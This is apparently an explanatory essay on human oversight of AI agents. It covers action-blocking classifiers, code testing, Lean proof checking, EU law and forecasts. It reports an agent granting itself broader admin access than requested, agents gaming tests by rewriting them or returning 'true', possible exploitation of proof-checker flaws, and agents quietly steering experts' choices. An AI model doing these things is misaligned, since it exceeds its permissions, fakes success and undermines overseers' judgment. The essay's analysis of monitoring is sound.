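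When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

Anthropic and its customers both set the standard for the automatic checks. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside the organization. Customers can add rules and exceptions and list the services they trust. They can also require a person's approval for particular tools, even in auto mode, so the sales manager's firm could require approval for every email to clients.

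The standard also depends on the user's messages, because an action that would normally be too risky may be fine if the user asked for it. The classifier therefore has to infer intent as well. For example, a user who says "cancel my job" hasn't authorized the agent to cancel whichever job has the most similar name.

In tests from March 2026, the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at Anthropic, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Because these were errors about user intent, automatic checks should improve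 if AI systems get better at understanding their users, as the forecast expects.

A check also has to let harmless work through. The experiment with the testers didn't measure this, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the March tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would stop four or five harmless actions for every dangerous one. Users can tolerate that because after a false alarm, the agent usually just has to try once more, without interrupting anyone.

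Many mistakes never reach the classifier. If the sales agent fills a report with the value of orders booked when it should show payments received, it has only edited a file in its own project folder. Anthropic doesn't have the classifier check such edits because users can inspect and undo them later, which assumes that somebody will review them.

### Scenarios the coding agent can't see

A team at the software company StrongDM went further and banned people from reviewing code. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team developed its method in response to a problem with ordinary tests. When the tests were stored alongside the code, an agent could rewrite a test to match its code or write code that passed without doing the job, for example by making a function return "true" whatever the input.

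The team replaced these tests with scenarios, which describe a user's whole experience with the software, and often stored them outside the code. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares this to hiring outside testers in Willison (2026), *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*. The agents don't know exactly what the testers will try. Models run the software through the scenarios many times and judge the results, which the team summarizes as

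satisfaction = runs likely to satisfy the user ÷ all runs.

The team also had agents build working imitations of services its software connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

The gap between visible and hidden cases in *AgentSWE* supports hiding the scenarios, but hidden scenarios can lose some of their value if agents get the results after every round and keep revising the code until it passes. The agents can then fit their work to the scenarios without reading them.

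People at StrongDM set the standard by specifying the software and shaping the scenarios, but a model decides whether each run meets it. Faults can go undetected if no scenario covers them, if an imitation of a service behaves differently from the real one, or if the judging model is wrong. The average can also hide a serious fault. Satisfaction of 98% across 50 scenarios could mean that each one fails occasionally or that one fails every time. StrongDM's software manages people's access to other services, so the scenario that always fails might be the one for removing a former employee's access.

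McCarthy's account shows that a team can work without reading code, but he reports no figures on how many faults reached customers, so it doesn't show how much the team loses by working this way. Willison thought security software was the last thing one would expect people to build like this. He was also troubled by McCarthy's suggestion that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month. That pays for writing the code as well as testing it, but a comparison with human review should include the cost of automatic checks as well as the cost of a reviewer's time.

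### Checking a proof without reading it

Automatic checking works best in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost 24 years. Lean's users certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

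They could do so because a small program, Lean's kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. People have to make sure only that the proof is of the right statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the statement, which takes up two lines of Lean. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

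Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Its definition and the statement are part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formalization of this theory, including the hypothesis, more than a year before the proof appeared. The standard therefore came from people who had no part in producing the proof, and the agents couldn't change it to suit their work.

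The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four grounds for their certification:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

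One of those checkers needed only three and a quarter minutes on a powerful computer.

The checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how AI models became very good in 2026 at finding flaws in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a flaw instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one try unless someone told it to. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. His checker was among those that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

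These precautions leave very little room for execution errors, but the statement can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily that can happen with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the obvious way to write it in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check.

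In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. According to Xena, 290 of them came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader told only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Checking proofs in Lean was still useful. Three papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error, the sort of mistake a proof checker catches.

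Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a computer-checked proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reported no known claim, as of mid-November, that anyone had carefully checked the parts defining the 26 exceptional cases. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs, partly because non-experts have trouble telling whether a formal statement matches the result its authors describe.

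Few office tasks have a standard this precise. The sales manager's firm could use a program to check that the total equals all payments dated July to September minus all refunds. But someone would first have to decide to subtract refunds, and the manager may not have thought about them until the report arrived.

### Dangerous commands and unwanted reports

The 13.6% and 89% figures measure how well people and a classifier block dangerous commands, not how well either can judge whether a report is what its user wanted. Almost everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't delete a customer database without permission, so a company can write one rule that suits most of its users. But whether a report should count orders or payments depends on the manager. A manager who would approve a dangerous command without reading it may still notice immediately that a report contains the wrong figures.

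Adobe and Nuro, two Anthropic customers that use auto mode, have largely stopped approving agents' actions but still review their output. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, after which engineers review the finished code changes. At Nuro, agents work through the night and have their changes ready for review by morning.

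Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. The earlier calculation supports this advice, because a single mistake there could cost far more than $17,550, and an engineer who reads every command carefully should catch more than 5% of what the classifier misses.

Output review has its own weakness, because an agent can influence the person who judges its work. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make several choices between two reasonable options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to favor one option, picked at random, but to remain honest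 and give way if the data clearly supported the other.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The agent's preference was random, so they would have matched it about half the time if it had no influence. In the simplest model, an analyst either follows the agent or decides independently and agrees with it half the time. The agent would then have determined about 72% of the choices, since 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their reasons. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as reflecting their own ideas more than the AI's.

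Either option was defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to agree, but their approval is weak evidence of what they would have chosen on their own. The study was small, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. If the effect is anywhere near this large in ordinary work, a manager who approves a report may be accepting the agent's preferences without realizing it. An automatic check wouldn't help much, because neither option breaks a rule.

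Careful output review also takes time that people may not have. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Many instead build tools to help them monitor the agents' work. Automatic checks on actions can free some time for output review. A manager who hands 100 approvals a day to a classifier, at 16 seconds each, saves about 27 minutes, almost enough to check one more report that takes half an hour to review.

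## Legal responsibility and the removal of review in stages

A firm may have to keep its reviewers even if they catch too few errors to justify their cost. Review makes someone responsible for the result, and it can protect people who had no say in the firm's decision to use AI. If a bank's AI lending agent turns down a reliable borrower because it has confused her with someone of the same name, she needs a person with the power to reconsider her case and change the decision.

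Responsibility can also prevent errors that reading wouldn't catch. An engineer who has to sign for a bridge design may overlook a wrong figure on page 300, but has good reason to insist on a second set of calculations or to refuse an impossible deadline. This only works if the engineer has the power to insist or refuse.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain uses in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but an agent that drafts sales reports would not normally be one of them. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate,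 the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 therefore gives people the means to intervene, but it mostly doesn't require them to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

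Organizations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It attributes the burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

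Once the rules apply, regulators will have to decide how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A company with a stop button and trained staff might pass a checklist even if its reviewers would approve nearly every error planted in an experiment.

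The wording on automation bias has a related weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can warn a hospital's staff not to trust the system too much, but the warning won't help if the hospital gives them ten seconds to review each case.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan is a typical example. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the person can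 still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

A bank can't satisfy Article 22 by having a clerk sign every refusal without reading it. In their guidance, European data protection authorities call for meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An agent that understands the bank better wouldn't satisfy Article 22 either, because the right belongs to the applicant.

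The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal gives up the principle of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, may not accept the change. An early Council draft appeared to have removed the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But the European Parliament probably won't settle its position until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a new text and it takes effect.

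### Who is liable for code that nobody read

A team at StrongDM lets AI agents write and test the company's access-management software without human code review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* asks whether the engineers who designed the process, the provider of the AI model or the company that sold the software would be liable if it failed because of an error no person had seen. It doesn't settle the question, but it argues that product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties all developed without this kind of software in mind.

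Suppose the error lets a dismissed employee keep access to a customer's files and copy them. The customer would probably seek compensation first from the company that sold the software, because the two have a contract. But software contracts commonly provide the product "as is" and limit the seller's liability, so the customer might still have to bear most of the loss.

The customer could also claim that the seller was negligent, meaning it didn't take reasonable care. A court would then have to decide whether it is careless to sell code that nobody has read. If the seller's automatic tests catch more faults than human reviewers would, the seller could argue that it was more careful than its competitors. The court would have little to compare the test results with because, as the Stanford Law School article points out, no industry standard defines a good enough score on such tests.

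Where strict product liability applies, the customer would not have to prove carelessness. The court would ask whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm, so it would matter much less whether anyone had read the code. Fault is harder to judge when no human has read the code, but the customer may still have someone to sue.

It also makes the software harder to sell honestly. A seller could truthfully say that agents wrote the code, other agents tested it on imitations of the customer's services, and the scores were above the seller's threshold. Most buyers couldn't judge whether that was good enough, or whether the agents that wrote the code and the agents that tested it were likely to miss the same faults.

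The article suggests that a confident seller could offer a new kind of warranty, based on test scores or on how many situations the tests cover. When the article appeared in 2026, no seller had offered one, and insurers had no category for software that no person had reviewed. Because the seller would have to pay for its customers' losses under such a warranty, it would count those losses when deciding whether human review was worth the cost. Before offering one, the seller and its insurer would need to know how often unreviewed work fails.

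### Acne prescriptions in Utah

One way to find out whether human review is still needed is to remove it gradually and watch the results. Utah is doing this in a pilot with Nolla Health that began on October 5, 2026. Nolla's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), which the company says is a first for the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but a renewal only continues an existing treatment.

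For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

After the 100th patient, the physician no longer approves prescriptions beforehand, and so cannot stop a bad one from reaching the patient. By the time the physician reads it, the patient may have already started the treatment. The physician can still warn the patient and learn how often the AI is wrong, but the AI may do more harm than in the first stage even with the same error rate.

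The pilot also limits the harm an error can do, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. An unsuitable cream is less likely to cause lasting damage than the wrong heart medication.

Understanding the patient's wishes better would do little to reduce the remaining risk. Someone who asks for help with acne has made the goal fairly clear, but the AI might still mistake another skin condition, such as rosacea, for acne and prescribe a treatment that makes that condition worse.

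### What a clean record proves

Even if the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the AI may still make them. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without one.

To work out what a clean record does rule out, let p be the true rate of serious errors and n the number of cases. If the cases are independent and all carry the same risk, the chance of seeing no errors is

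P(no errors in n cases) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This result is often called the rule of three. Lijo's figure of 352 defect-free drafts to show a defect rate below 0.85% follows the same rule.

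The rule assumes that the physician notices every serious error. If the physician notices only a share d of them, a clean record shows only that the rate of noticed errors, p × d, is low. The bound on the true rate then rises to 3 ÷ (n × d). The last column of the table sets d to 60%, the invented catch rate from the earlier examples.

| Clean cases | Upper bound if the physician catches every serious error | Upper bound if the physician catches 60% |
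|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of Utah's first stage) | 3% | 5% |
| 500 (end of the second stage) | 0.6% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

A record of 500 patients with no serious errors is still compatible with a rate of about one serious error per 167 prescriptions. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error, 60 times as many as the first two stages provide together.

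One serious error in 500 cases raises the upper bound on the rate of serious errors from 0.6% to about 0.95%. It would take about 790 cases in total, with only that one error, to bring it back to 0.6%.

A physician who checked a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would take about 29 years to collect 30,000 cases. The sample is more useful for detecting a large rise in serious errors. If a fault raised the rate to 5%, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one serious error, so an attentive physician would probably notice the problem within two weeks. If the rate rose to 0.1%, the physician would take about a year, on average, to come across the first one.

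Reliability is even harder to demonstrate for tasks that depend on one person's preferences. In the earlier example, a failed sales report could cost the firm a $50,000 account, and the manager could safely skip review only if the chance of failure was below about 1 in 1,500. Demonstrating that would take about 4,500 reports without a failure, or more than 86 years of review at one report a week.

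The agent's developer could collect 4,500 reports much faster by combining records from many firms, but those records would show how well the agent serves managers in general. If most managers count orders booked and this one counts payments received, the other managers' clean records provide little evidence about the risk to this one.

### When the record stops applying

Like conformal prediction, the rule of three depends on future cases resembling past ones, so a new group of users can make the record less reliable even if the system stays the same. Suppose only 20 of Nolla's first 500 patients are teenagers and there are no serious errors. The upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 0.6% for all 500 patients, but about 14% for teenagers alone. If the company then started advertising to schools, the overall record would be a poor guide to the risk for its new patients.

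A new model version raises a similar problem. It may be better on average and still make an error that the old version never made, perhaps because it handles a drug allergy differently. If the old version handled 30,000 cases without error and the new one has handled 100 without error, then strictly speaking only those 100 count, and the upper bound on the new version's error rate is 3%. That is too pessimistic if the update only changed the color of a button, but it may be reasonable if the developer replaced the whole model.

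Frequent updates can prevent any one version of a model from building a long record. If a service treats 100 patients a month and replaces its model every two months, no version will have a record of more than 200 cases. The upper bound for each version will then never fall below 1.5%, however long the service operates.

Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on old cases and comparing its decisions with the old version's. A physician would then need to review only the cases where the decisions differ. This works well for prescriptions, where the information about the patient stays the same. It works less well for an agent that asks questions or takes many steps, because the new version may ask something the recorded user never answered. Returning to an earlier stage of review for the first few hundred cases would provide more direct evidence but would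 cost more.

Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates must meet the high-risk requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption for unchanged systems means companies don't have to redesign every existing product, but it also gives them a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant changes.

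### One radiologist instead of two

A randomized trial can provide better evidence than a clean record because it compares the new arrangement with the old one on similar people at the same time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such a trial among about 106,000 women in Sweden. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

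Interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's report on the full results (2026). If ordinary screening takes two readings per mammogram, the AI group averaged about 1.1.

In the trial, screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. Screening with AI did not produce more false alarms.

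Sensitivity can rise without any benefit to patients, though. Suppose screening finds 74 cancers and misses 26, for a sensitivity of 74%. If it then finds 33 more that would never have caused symptoms, sensitivity rises to 107 out of 133, or about 80%, even though screening still misses the same 26. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is therefore a better test of whether AI helps. It was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

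The results are still strong evidence that most of these mammograms don't need a second human reader when the first has help from AI. They can't show what would happen without the first reader, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. A health service that wanted to remove the last reader from low-risk mammograms would need another trial, and would have to wait for the results because many missed cancers are only found months or years after screening.

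A fixed review requirement can also become wasteful. The trial found no sign that patients were worse off when most mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two. A rule requiring two readers for every mammogram would still have taken up time that radiologists could spend on patients who need further tests.

### The case for keeping people in charge

Some objections to removing human review don't depend on how accurate a particular system is. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which of the developer's tools to use, and how and when to use them. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, the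 model writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument largely on what the developer can still prevent. An agent with a fixed set of tools can't contact outsiders if none of the tools allow it, but one that can write any program may find a way the developer never thought of. Privacy and security therefore become harder to protect, and a wrong result can lead to further errors without anyone noticing. They accept that more autonomy can also make agents more helpful and efficient. But they favor semi-autonomous systems, which leave people with some control, because they find no clear benefit in full autonomy.

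They also consider the argument that highly capable autonomous AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that if anyone develops such a system, people should always keep some control over it. Whether that is right depends partly on how quickly the system must act. If an agent has to respond to a cyberattack within seconds, waiting for approval could make it useless, but a person could still set its limits in advance and switch it off.

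Mitchell and colleagues base their analysis on product descriptions, surveys, case studies and earlier research. They don't measure how quickly risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next or how much human control reduces it. Their definition of "fully autonomous" is also hard to apply. Ordinary coding agents already qualify under their table of levels, because they write and run new code. Elsewhere, they limit the term to systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sealed test environment. Under the narrower definition, a firm could stop reading its agents' output without making them fully autonomous.

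Microsoft takes a similar position in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models. THE Journal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

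Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, 2026). This is a reason to keep an off switch and someone with the authority to use it, even for a system with an excellent record, but not a reason to read every report.

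### Blame without control

Requiring human review can also make things worse. Suppose a clinic requires a physician to approve 60 AI prescriptions an hour, and one of them harms a patient. The physician's name is on the prescription, but the clinic allowed only a minute to check it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The physician takes the blame, which protects the clinic and the company that made the AI.

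The patient may also be worse off than if no physician were involved. A patient who believes a doctor has checked a prescription has less reason to question it, and the clinic has less reason to pay for an automatic check that would work better.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a case in which human control worked. In 1980, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading toward North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. They had a second source of information, time to consult it and the authority to call off the response. A physician who has one minute to review a patient and sees only the AI's own summary lacks both a second source and the time to consult one.

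Article 26 addresses part of this problem by requiring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. An organization could test whether its overseers have real control by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and recording what happens when someone refuses approval. If overseers miss most of the errors, or get into trouble for causing delays, it is unfair to hold them responsible for the results. The organization could give them more time and better information. If that isn't practical, it would be more honest for the organization to stop asking for their signatures and accept responsibility itself.

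People could then be held responsible for the decisions they make. In a pilot like Utah's, the company chooses the model and decides when to update it, and the state decides when the pilot can move to the next stage. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week can fairly be held responsible for reporting any problems with those 20, but not for the prescriptions nobody read.

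## Forecasts of when review will end, and the trends behind them

Utah's pilot reduces review once enough patients have passed through each stage. Public forecasts about the end of review tend to give a date instead, and the best-known ones are about software. The reasons behind these forecasts matter more than the dates, because programmers could stop reading code even if AI hasn't become any better at understanding what they want.

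### What the forecasters expect

In January 2026, Nicholas Zakas, who created the code-checking tool ESLint, predicted that models would become better code reviewers than people. That could happen even if models learned nothing more about their users, since a model can spot a security hole without knowing why the user wanted the program.

In *Nobody is going to read the code*, Loker (May 2026) predicted that within 12 months most developers would not be looking at code at all. Loker's employer, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review, so it would profit if the forecast came true.

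Loker makes this forecast despite thinking that AI tools are still much worse than people at writing correct code, and doesn't expect them to stop making mistakes soon. CodeRabbit compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found logic and correctness problems 75% more often in AI's changes than in people's. Security problems were up to 2.74 times as common. Loker argues that human reviewers are bad at catching these faults, especially in changes of 10,000 lines, and will give up trying. Loker expects automated tools to read the code instead, while developers check whether the new feature does what they asked for. The same figures could justify producing less code and reading it more carefully, but Loker doesn't think companies will give up the speed of AI coding.

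Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, expects people to stop reading code, as they have stopped typing it, though he is less sure when. He admits that it isn't yet safe to stop, but already works as if he had to. Fixed rules block common faults early, and several models then review each change. One is given only the change, another the whole project and a third only the specification. For a live football score service, for example, Martin would have his agent write tests to check that the scores match the games, that no passwords leak and that answers arrive within a fifth of a second.

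Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the finished software himself, because different models can all agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. He is therefore still reviewing output, even though he never reads the code. Loker also leaves it to people to decide whether they got what they wanted. Both forecasts therefore rest on automatic checks. Under the earlier cost rule, a check that removed every execution error in the original example would raise the threshold for review from about $425 to about $667, but the agent would still misread 5% of requests.

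Boris Cherny has guessed that Claude Code users might soon not need to ask for a plan, which is closer to a forecast about intent. But an agent that plans without being asked can still show the plan to the user for approval.

Andrew Ambrosino, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, expects people to stay involved for much longer, even though OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to promise more from AI. In LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), he predicts that over the next five to ten years AI will take on longer and harder engineering tasks "within a framework shaped by human intent and review", because he thinks deciding what to build and what is worth releasing takes context, accountability and taste.

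### What Claude Code's users have done so far

The most detailed evidence on how people's habits are changing comes from Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers sessions with Claude Code and about a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A "turn" in the table lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

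| Measure | Starting point | Later point |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could take every action without approval | about 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | about 9% (more experienced users) |
| Human interventions per session inside Anthropic | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
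| Length of the longest turns (one in a thousand) | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

The first two rows can both be true because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. Experienced users more often let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that they still supervise, but in a different way. Alternatively, people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

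The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have learned to trust the tool or started giving it bigger jobs. Anthropic thinks models could already handle more independence than people give them. If so, review could fall further without a new model. But the typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived.

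Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, its stops increased faster than users' interruptions did. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted, they most often supplied missing technical context or corrections (32%). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through. This roughly indicates how often people form new wishes while watching an agent work, but it leaves out people who waited for the result before asking for something different.

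In the data from other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step is impractical when a job has hundreds of steps, so people may give the least step-by-step approval to the hardest work.

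These figures mostly concern action approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The 70% figure is a better indicator for the intent forecast than any count of approvals, because users should have to make a smaller share of the decisions about what to do if Claude is learning to anticipate what they want. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. There may have been fewer mistakes to fix, but people may also have found other uses for the tool, since the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled.

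In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Most actions in these sessions no longer wait for the user's approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other apps on these plans.

This makes later adoption figures harder to interpret, because a user who runs auto mode in December may never have opened the settings, while one who switched off approvals in January chose to do so. Even before the change, though, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

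### People still read much of the code

Review of AI output has lasted better than approval of agents' actions. In a survey of 400 engineers that LeadDev reported in April 2026, 57% of organizations required people to review all AI-generated code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. In that survey, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access, without looking closely.

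A third of the way into Loker's 12 months, half of these developers said they were still reading carefully. They may not keep it up, because 69% of the whole group agreed that line-by-line review can't keep pace with agents. The sample was far from random, since the researchers recruited mostly through social media and discarded 380 of 583 responses, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. The remaining responses are self-reported, and few people like to admit that they don't read the code.

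Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common answer, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Better inference of what users want would therefore remove a common reason for intervening. But when they asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers mentioned limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what they are doing or a way to undo it. Developers who can reliably undo an agent's actions could reasonably stop approving them, even if the agent understood users no better than before.

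### How quickly agents are improving

The argument that human review will end soon starts with the speed of AI progress. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave it a one-in-five chance of passing about 40 hours. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

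METR published its latest update on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That would put the year's result near the top of Cotra's range.

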